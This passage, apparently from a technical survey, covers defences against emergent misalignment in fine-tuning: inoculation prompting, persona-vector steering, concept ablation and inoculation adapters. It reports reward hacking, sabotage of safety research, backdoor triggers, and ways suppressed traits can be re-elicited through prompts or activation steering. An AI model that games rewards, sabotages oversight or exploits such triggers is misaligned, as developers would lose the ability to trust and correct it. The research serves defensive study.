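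A member of the Wichers team gives a somewhat different explanation in the discussion of the forum post *Inoculation prompting*. The team's original idea was that a model which cheats on request is still following instructions, so training on the cheating wouldn't make it disobedient. The revised idea is that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training wouldn't strengthen a cheating persona. In terms of the formula, if a share $f$ of the examples shows the trait, the average slope is $p - f$. With $f$ at 0.5 and $p$ at 0.9, training makes the trait less likely under that prompt.

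### Irrelevant prompts, Alice and Bob

Under either explanation, a prompt should inoculate against the trait only if it makes the trait more likely. Tan and colleagues tested this on the insecure-code dataset by measuring how well different prompts prevented emergent misalignment. The general prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" worked well, as did a specific prompt about subtle errors in the model's code. A placebo worded much like the specific prompt but without any mention of errors did not work, and neither did a meaningless string.

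Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning, then how well it inoculated. The correlation between the two was 0.57 for cheating on programming tests, 0.57 for flattery, 0.69 for abusive replies and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Developers can therefore screen prompts without fine-tuning a model with each one, though they will misjudge some. With the base model of Qwen 2 7B, no prompt brought out any cheating, yet several inoculated well. The prompts may have made cheating more likely but still too rare to appear in the samples. Even so, this result fits the theory less well than the others.

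Tan's team also tested prompts with invented meanings. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish, using one of the names as the inoculation prompt. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish, although it has no effect on a model that hasn't learned the association. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect in the expected direction, and the team doesn't know why. The experiment is good evidence that inoculation depends on the behaviour a model has learned to associate with a prompt, since neither prompt mentions capitals or Spanish.

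Part of the effect occurs because a fixed prompt can make whatever a model learns depend on that prompt, even if the wording is arbitrary (Riché and Warncke, 2026, *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*). Removing the prompt then weakens the wanted trait as well, which might explain why GPT-4.1 used fewer capitals. Rephrasing the prompt from one example to the next restores the wanted trait but also brings back more of the unwanted one.

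The prompt's meaning still seems to matter beyond this effect. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* describes tests on three 6.9-billion-parameter models, two of which had undergone pretraining designed to improve their behaviour. Prompts that asked for the trait worked better than placebos, and strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3% in all three models. Pretraining on stories about well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment in experiments by Tice and colleagues, so inoculation may be a useful addition to such pretraining.

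### Choosing what to inoculate against

The choice of prompt determines which trait the model avoids learning. Tan and colleagues used the "malicious, evil" prompt on three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The prompt substantially reduced broad misbehaviour on all three. But the models still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, when tested without the prompt, probably because the prompt asked for malice, not security flaws. Preventing insecure code would require a different prompt.

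Wichers and colleagues used inoculation prompting against the narrow behaviour itself. They trained the Qwen 2 base model on programming answers that returned a fixed value to pass the one visible test, and told it during training that its code should fail on all other inputs. Even when all the training answers were of this kind, two of the four inoculation prompts produced a model that did better than the original. The model presumably still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from these answers.

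The exact wording can matter a great deal. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Flattery is difficult for this method in any case. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's wrong answer on a version of the test designed to rule out shortcuts. To correct the user, a model has to stop agreeing, work out the right answer and say so.

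Inoculation can also protect against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in the training data. Tan's team mixed 6,000 insecure programming answers with 6,000 secure ones, and included a secret string in the user's message only for the insecure answers. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that misbehaved when the string was present. The team largely prevented this with a prompt describing an assistant that is malicious only when the user's message contains "an unusual token". They didn't have to know the string or which examples contained it. Prompts that mentioned malice without a trigger were much less effective, so a developer would have to guess roughly what kind of attack to expect. The team also found early signs that inoculation reduces subliminal learning.

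### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so an inoculation prompt affects both what it does and what it learns. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested inoculation prompting in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. Their models learned to cheat on programming tasks and then showed broader misalignment, such as sabotaging safety research. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompting reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. Africa and Holmes add in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) that the company used it in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

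The prompt had to be present while the models were generating their answers. When MacDiarmid's team instead added it to finished attempts and fine-tuned a model on them, misalignment remained, especially on tests where the model acts through tools. Mallen, who worked on the Wichers paper, notes that general prompts work well in reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning often needs a prompt that describes the exact misbehaviour. A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model produces whatever kind of cheating the prompt suggests to it, so the prompt and the behaviour match. In supervised fine-tuning, the cheating answers have already been written by someone else, so a general prompt may not match them.

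Attempts to reproduce the result outside Anthropic have had mixed success. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Without inoculation, the models that learned to cheat became more misaligned. When the prompt stated that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", models still cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues, whose tests Jose and Stastny adapted, had found no measurable benefit from inoculation in their own models.

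Jose and Stastny also tried putting the same message in documents that the model was trained on before reinforcement learning, which would help if a developer couldn't control the later prompts. The documents, about 56,000 in total, presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training environments. The model then expressed approval of reward hacking and defended it when challenged. After reinforcement learning, however, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without being trained on the documents.

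The researchers suggest that documents can create a new association but don't easily replace an existing one, in this case the link between cheating and being a bad AI. In support of this, models trained on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views adopted those views after learning to cheat. The Alice and Bob experiment also relied on new associations. For now, documents don't seem to be a safe substitute for a prompt.

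### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

An inoculated model still learns to associate the unwanted trait with a request for it. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on several kinds of harmful advice with the "malicious, evil" prompt. On average, the models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time when the researchers put the training prompt back.

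It may not be a serious problem if a user asks for an evil assistant and gets one, but Dubiński and colleagues found that innocent prompts can have a similar effect. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same inoculation prompt, and it later gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did this.

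Even a prompt that means the opposite of the inoculation prompt can trigger the unwanted behaviour. In another experiment, the team used 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, all with the same unusual formatting. Without inoculation, the trained models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in that format. The team then inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and in nine of them the persona largely disappeared without a system prompt. It returned almost every time under the training prompt, and often under "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, so the severity of the problem is hard to predict.

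The same weakness affects one of Betley's control datasets, in which users request insecure code for purposes such as teaching. These requests act as a natural form of inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained on this dataset seemed safe in ordinary tests but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question was worded as a request for class materials.

All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on answers from another source, whereas the models in Anthropic's experiments reasoned before writing their own answers. To test whether this difference matters, the team trained models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. The table shows how often the models later gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the training prompt was present.

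| Model | Training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Written by GPT-4.1 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written with reasoning, which was then removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written with reasoning, which was kept | 3.1% |

When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, prompts that resembled or contradicted the training prompt no longer caused misalignment. A similar experiment with Qwen3-32B found no such benefit, so the method isn't dependable. Reasoning seems to help, perhaps because the model explains in it that the user wants a wrong answer. But most of the improvement for DeepSeek-V3.1 came before the model was given any reasoning text, so something else about those answers must also matter. The experiments help explain Anthropic's good results, but nobody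 has looked as thoroughly for hidden triggers after full reinforcement learning.

### Predicting the triggers

A developer would like to know which prompts are dangerous without trying them all. Kwon and colleagues compared prompts by the internal activity they produce just before the model starts its answer. If $h(q,t)$ is that activity for question $q$ under system prompt $t$, and $\mu$ is its average over the inoculated training examples, the similarity of a prompt to the training context is

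$$a(t) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \cos\big(h(q,t),\, \mu\big)$$

where $Q$ is a set of test questions and the cosine is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction. The researchers compared this measure with the similarity of the prompts' wording and meaning, as judged by a separate text model. The table shows the rank correlation of each with how strongly a prompt brought the behaviour back.

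| Behaviour | Model | Internal similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

This helps explain why a prompt with an opposite or unrelated meaning can trigger the behaviour. The model may represent it much like the training prompt. Developers could use the measure to decide which prompts to test first. But it can only rank prompts that someone has thought of, and the researchers didn't test whether changing the internal activity changes the behaviour.

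### Setting aside a few clean examples

If every training example has the inoculation prompt, the model gets no training in how to behave without it. Stratified inoculation prompting, which Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) describe in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, is meant to fix this. The developer finds a small set of examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one (5% of the data in the paper) and repeats them until they make up 25% of training. These clean examples get varied prompts, including neutral ones, unrelated statements and instructions not to show the unwanted trait. The remaining examples get the usual inoculation prompt.

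The researchers tested the method on six pairs of traits, such as giving historical background and recommending dangerous stunts. The table compares the method with ordinary inoculation on the same data. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the score for the unwanted trait is an average over prompts that don't ask for it.

| Unwanted trait | Wanted trait, ordinary | Wanted trait, stratified | Unwanted trait, ordinary | Unwanted trait, stratified |
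|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 93.6 | 95.4 | 50.7 | 25.3 |
| Capital letters | 52.9 | 71.2 | 31.1 | 5.2 |
| Poetic style | 67.9 | 81.0 | 21.0 | 14.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 76.7 | 83.0 | 62.5 | 31.6 |
| Harmful financial advice | 87.9 | 80.1 | 79.1 | 28.6 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 82.9 | 90.2 | 72.9 | 29.7 |

The unwanted trait became weaker in every case, and the wanted trait became stronger in all but one. Ordinary inoculation with the same repetition of clean examples did less well, so the repetition explains only part of the gain. Emergent misalignment also fell, from 28.5% to 12.6% for financial advice, but remained above the 3.3% rate from before fine-tuning.

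Training only on the clean 5% is a serious alternative if the unwanted trait is dangerous. For financial advice, it reduced the unwanted trait's score to 9.5, compared with 28.6 for stratified inoculation. But the wanted trait, use of technical terms, scored only 34.2, compared with 80.1 for stratified inoculation. Stratified inoculation is therefore most useful when the mixed examples teach something the developer can't get elsewhere.

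Mistakenly including bad examples in the clean set made the unwanted trait much more common, whereas inoculating good examples unnecessarily did little harm. It is therefore safer for a developer to leave doubtful examples out of the clean set. This set can be small, because repetition also helped when it was only 1% of the data. However, the mistakes in this test were random, and a real classifier's mistakes probably would not be.

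After stratified inoculation, a user can still get the trait by asking for it. Given the original instruction for capital letters, the model still scored 90.6 out of 100. In the advice experiments, the most troublesome harmless prompts had the same form as the inoculation prompt, such as "You give thorough financial advice", which replaces "reckless" with "thorough". Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened the response to the original instruction by including clean answers under it in training, but the trait fell only roughly in proportion to the share of answers they replaced.

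### Teaching the model a new word

Ordinary English prompts overlap with what users type, so two groups replaced them with an invented word that exists only as a new token in the model's vocabulary. Meaningless prompts don't inoculate, and a new token initially means nothing to the model, so the developer first has to teach the model what the word means.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, did this with 300 million tokens of synthetic documents. The documents describe a "quarantine" mode, marked by the new token, in which AI systems may misbehave for research purposes but outside of which they behave well. The team trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on these documents and then on ordinary conversations. They then fine-tuned it on risky financial, medical and sports advice, using a system prompt that put it in quarantine mode.

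Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a similar model that hadn't been trained on the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The model also kept harmless features of the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German. Unlike Jose and Stastny, the team controlled the prompts in the later training, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

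Ordinary inoculation prompting did as well as the new method on the broader tests, was better at preventing risky advice, and took much less effort. The new method had one advantage in reinforcement learning: when the model got rewards only for risky advice, the best set of documents stopped the misbehaviour from spreading in every run, while ordinary inoculation failed in at least one. When the rewards also depended on following formatting instructions, ordinary inoculation worked better.

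The new word also failed to stop users from triggering the behaviour. Telling the model in plain English that it was "in quarantine mode" raised risky advice from 21% to 51%, about the same as with no inoculation, and "sandbox mode" raised it to 38%. The method was also hard to tune. It worked less well with six times as many documents, and the settings chosen for this model failed on a 30-billion-parameter one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that with too many documents, the model may learn the misbehaviour better than the condition attached to it.

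Africa and Holmes instead teach the new token its meaning by freezing the model and training only the numbers that represent the token. They use about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. The training tasks include naming the trait with the new word and recognising which of two answers shows more of it. They then use the token alone as the inoculation prompt, along with clean examples as in the stratified method. Before release, they delete the token from the vocabulary, so if a user types something that looks like it, the software breaks the text into ordinary tokens.

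On the main tests, typing the English description of the trait made models give misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time after stratified inoculation, compared with at most 8% with the new token. The new-token method also worked against reward hacking, but it did worse than stratified inoculation on flattery and harassment. One of the three models also lost some of the wanted trait.

Deleting the token blocks the usual way of triggering the behaviour but leaves the behaviour in the network. Africa and Holmes used the model's weights to search for a system prompt to bring it back, and largely succeeded on Google's Gemma and partly on OLMo, but not on Qwen. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model could run the same search. With the removable modules of Ward and colleagues, less of the behaviour appeared in ordinary use, but Gemma and Qwen also kept less of the wanted trait.

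## Steering a model's internal activations during fine-tuning

A developer can change the network's internal activations during training instead of adding an inoculation prompt. Preventative steering adds a pattern associated with an unwanted trait. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes such patterns so that the model can't use them as it learns. Both interventions stop when training ends.

### A trait as a difference of averages

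In Qwen2.5-14B, a layer's activations for one token are 5,120 numbers, which form a point in a 5,120-dimensional space. A trait corresponds to a direction in that space if moving the point that way makes the model show more of the trait.

Runjin Chen, Arditi and other researchers published an automatic way to find these directions in *Persona Vectors* (2025). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it needs only a plain-language description of the trait. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposite system prompts, such as "evil" and "helpful" ones, and into questions likely to bring the trait out. The model under study answers the questions under both prompts, and a judge model discards answers that don't fit their prompt. The persona vector for layer $\ell$ is

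$$v_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\text{trait}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{opposite}}$$

where each $\bar h_\ell$ is the average activation over the tokens of the remaining answers. Grammar, subject matter and anything else the two sets share should mostly cancel out.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these directions form early in pretraining and still steer the model after its later training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, added a set of directions for reckless behaviour to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had received no harmful fine-tuning. Misaligned answers rose from 0% to as much as 45.4%. Training on narrow bad data can have broad effects, perhaps because it strengthens a character the model can already represent.

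### Why adding the trait reduces learning

Preventative steering replaces the activation $h_\ell$ at a chosen layer with

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

during fine-tuning, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose the bad training answers are most probable when the activation along $v$ is 10, and the model starts at 2. Ordinary training changes the weights to raise the activation. If steering adds 8, the weights have no reason to move in that direction. If it adds 12, the activation is too high, and training pushes the weights away from the trait. Once the developer stops adding the vector, the activation is back at 2 or lower.

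Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured this push in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using harmful advice as training data. For a loss $L$, they computed

$$C = \cos\left(-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_\ell},\, v_\ell\right)$$

which is positive when training pushes the activation towards the trait. It was 0.012 without a defence, 0.002 with inoculation prompts and −0.021 with steering. After training, the steered model's activations were 7.0 units less "evil" than the original model's, while ordinary fine-tuning made them 5.7 units more so.

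Inoculation prompts lowered the loss on the training answers from 3.70 to 3.36, as expected if they work by accounting for the trait in the data. Steering with the vector raised the loss to 3.97 at a strength that worked, so strong steering seems to work partly by overshooting the amount of the trait in the data.

To test whether the direction of the push matters, the team trained the model without steering and forced the push to point away from the trait. After one pass over the data, the model's "evil" score was 0.5 out of 100, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training. But when they removed the part of the push that pointed away from the trait during preventative steering, the score rose only from 23.6 to 43.2, so much of the protection must come from something else.

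### Steering in training or only at use

A developer could instead fine-tune normally and subtract the vector whenever the model answers. Chen and Arditi compared the two approaches in *follow up experiments on preventative steering* by teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Training on new facts can also make the model more likely to invent things, because a new fact resembles an invented one to the model.

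Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also increased hallucination. Both kinds of steering could reduce hallucination to its original level. When steering was strong enough to do so, accuracy on the new facts was 79% with preventative steering and 37% with steering at use. Preventative steering also preserved the model's MMLU score, which steering at use lowered substantially. Subtracting the vector during every answer probably makes the model less willing to state unfamiliar things, whether or not they are true.

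Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) got weaker suppression on three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. Fine-tuning on flattering or hallucinated answers raised the corresponding trait to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest preventative steering they tried, it still ranged from 28% to 95%. They steered only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer, and their training data contained direct examples of the trait. Either difference could explain the weaker suppression.

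Tang and colleagues also found that adding the hallucination vector during training had a side effect MMLU doesn't measure, making the models much better at refusing harmful requests. On one benchmark, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 4.4% of the time instead of 72.3%. The flattery vector had smaller effects that differed between models and tests. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, compliance with one set of unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, but together they suggest that developers who steer against one trait should also test refusals.

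### Screening data with the same direction

A persona vector can also flag training data before fine-tuning. The developer runs each example through the model and measures how far the activations on the answer $y$ point along the vector:

$$s(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t \in y} \frac{h_t \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Examples with high scores are candidates for removal. This is the fast method that Kowal and colleagues tested alongside influence scores.

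*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a harder test on two sets of training data that implanted the same seven false facts in different ways. The researchers scored both sets on eight traits using Qwen3.6-27B. Flattery was the only trait that distinguished the two sets for every fact, and also the one they found hardest to interpret as a sign of misalignment. Their screen covered only traits chosen in advance, so it couldn't flag data that would cause a problem nobody had thought of.

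### Projecting directions out

Casademunt and other researchers introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the steps. The developer first fine-tunes the model normally and records how its activations change. Statistical analysis or a sparse autoencoder breaks the change down into a few directions. A person or another model reads the text that activates each direction most strongly and selects the ones tied to the unwanted behaviour. The developer then fine-tunes the original model again, replacing each activation at the chosen layers with

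$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the unwanted concept. If $Q$ contains only the first axis of a two-dimensional space, the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Because the projection applies both when the model makes predictions and when the software computes updates, the model can't lower its loss by using those directions.

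Nadaf tested the same kind of projection on a model trained to give harmful advice, but took the directions from the original model instead of a fine-tuned one. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to none, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was trained on, with adherence falling from 0.902 to 0. Losing that advice did no harm, but the result leaves open whether the method can separate a wanted habit from a closely related unwanted one. Applying the projection only after training, while the model was answering, removed just 36% of the misalignment.

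Pushing activations away from the trait during training is a different operation, and it can backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment in which it raised broad misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter model from 24% to 51%, presumably because training compensated for the push. Projection doesn't always work well either. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that CAFT only modestly reduced the biases that narrow fine-tuning left in a model's activations.

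A gentler alternative is to penalise the unwanted directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after harmful fine-tuning and selected 20 sparse-autoencoder latents that could both cause and repair misalignment. They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty. For latents that rise with misalignment, it is

$$L_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} \max\left(0,\; z_k^{\theta} - z_k^{\text{base}}\right)^2\right]$$

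where $z_k^\theta$ and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ are the activity of latent $k$ in the model being trained and in the original. The penalty is zero unless training strengthens a latent. (Latents that fall with misalignment get the mirror image.)

Across six kinds of bad advice and insecure code, the penalty reduced broad misalignment by 93%, while the model's success at the narrow task fell by only about 4%. This was a better trade-off than the researchers got from preventative steering or inoculation prompting. However, misalignment gradually returned when they trained for more epochs, even with strong penalties. They found new latents in the same layer that could produce misalignment, so it had probably returned through these rather than the original 20.

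### Steering compared with inoculation prompting

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested preventative steering with an "evil" vector and inoculation with an "evil" prompt on the same data. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first to general questions and then to questions on the training data's subject.

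| Training data | General: no defence | General: steering | General: prompt | Same subject: no defence | Same subject: steering | Same subject: prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 53.2 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 16.5 | 22.7 | 3.9 | 18.1 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.5 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 14.7 |

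Steering prevented broad misalignment much better than the prompt did, but it also blocked more of the narrow behaviour. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the prompt worked well too. Neither method interfered with supervised training on harmless tasks, including answering questions in Faroese.

The results were very different in reinforcement learning. Training on school mathematics raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, with or without an inoculation prompt. With the "evil" vector, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the vector's strength. The vector presumably spoiled the answers that the model wrote and then learned from.

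Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by mixing 5% ordinary conversations into the training data, choosing ones that misaligned models predicted much worse than an aligned model did. This reduced broad misalignment by 94% and preserved the narrow behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in good examples can hide misbehaviour so that it appears only with particular prompts, so a developer using this method would have to check for that.

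Grant and colleagues adjusted steering and prompting to interfere about equally with a harmless habit, writing in capitals. Both methods reduced the "evil" score from about 92 to just over 30. They differed more when the starting model was already "evil" and training continued on similar data. Compared with training without a defence, steering lowered the score by 61 points, while a rotating set of three prompts lowered it by less than 1. A single fixed prompt did somewhat better than the rotating set but far worse than steering.

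Neither method was better on every model and trait. On Llama 3.1 8B, the "evil" score was 0.9 with prompts and 55.8 with steering. On Qwen3-4B, steering hardly reduced hallucination, though it almost eliminated talking like a pirate. Measuring $C$ before training would have predicted both Qwen3-4B results, because the hallucination data wasn't pushing the model along the vector. $C$ doesn't always predict the result, but measuring it requires no fine-tuning.

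### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues replace the prompt or vector with a small trained add-on. They first train a LoRA adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the real data, which shows both wanted and unwanted traits. With the notation used earlier for LoRA, a layer computes with

$$W_0 + B_{\text{bad}}A_{\text{bad}} + BA$$

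and only $B$ and $A$ change in the second stage. Before release, the developer discards the first adapter and keeps the second. (Removable modules in gradient routing instead collect unwanted knowledge from the training data itself.)

The team compared the methods in nine experiments on models from five families. On average, the basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than prompting or preventative steering did. Two versions with trainable gates, which control how strongly the adapter acts on each token, kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. CAFT did worse than the adapters on average. The error margins were wide, so the adapters' overall lead is uncertain. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect, which suggests that the trained trait matters.

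Adapters have a clearer advantage when a prompt can't produce the trait. In one experiment, the training answers were in French and encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that the model couldn't use on request. The adapter methods let the model learn French without reliably learning the cipher, whereas inoculation prompting failed. Prompting also failed against hate speech, which the model refused to write when asked. Preventative steering worked in two of the three experiments of this kind but failed in the third, which used a model without instruction training. Only adapters suppressed flattery in that model.

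### Knowing the trait, and triggers that remain

The methods require different knowledge about the unwanted trait. For preventative steering, the developer has to name the trait, and the model has to exhibit it clearly enough to yield a vector. An adapter needs examples of the trait, but examples from data unrelated to the task worked about as well as matched ones. CAFT and BLOCK-EM start from a model that already misbehaves, so the developer can discover the problem instead of predicting it, but someone still has to notice the misbehaviour.

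Riché and colleagues also looked for hidden triggers, using prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. Inoculation prompting left many triggers. Neither the team nor an automated auditor found any added by the basic adapter. The gated versions left some, though weaker than those from prompting. The team reports similar conclusions from wider tests that included preventative steering and CAFT. Grant and colleagues found that steering can still tie a trait to its training context. When they changed the system prompt between training and testing, most of the "evil" behaviour that had survived the defence disappeared.

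Direct requests for the unwanted trait could still bring it out after training with inoculation adapters and, to a lesser extent, after training on clean data. People who download the weights can also bring it out without asking for it in a prompt, by computing a persona vector and adding it to the model's activations as it runs. Nadaf did this to a model that had never been trained to misbehave.
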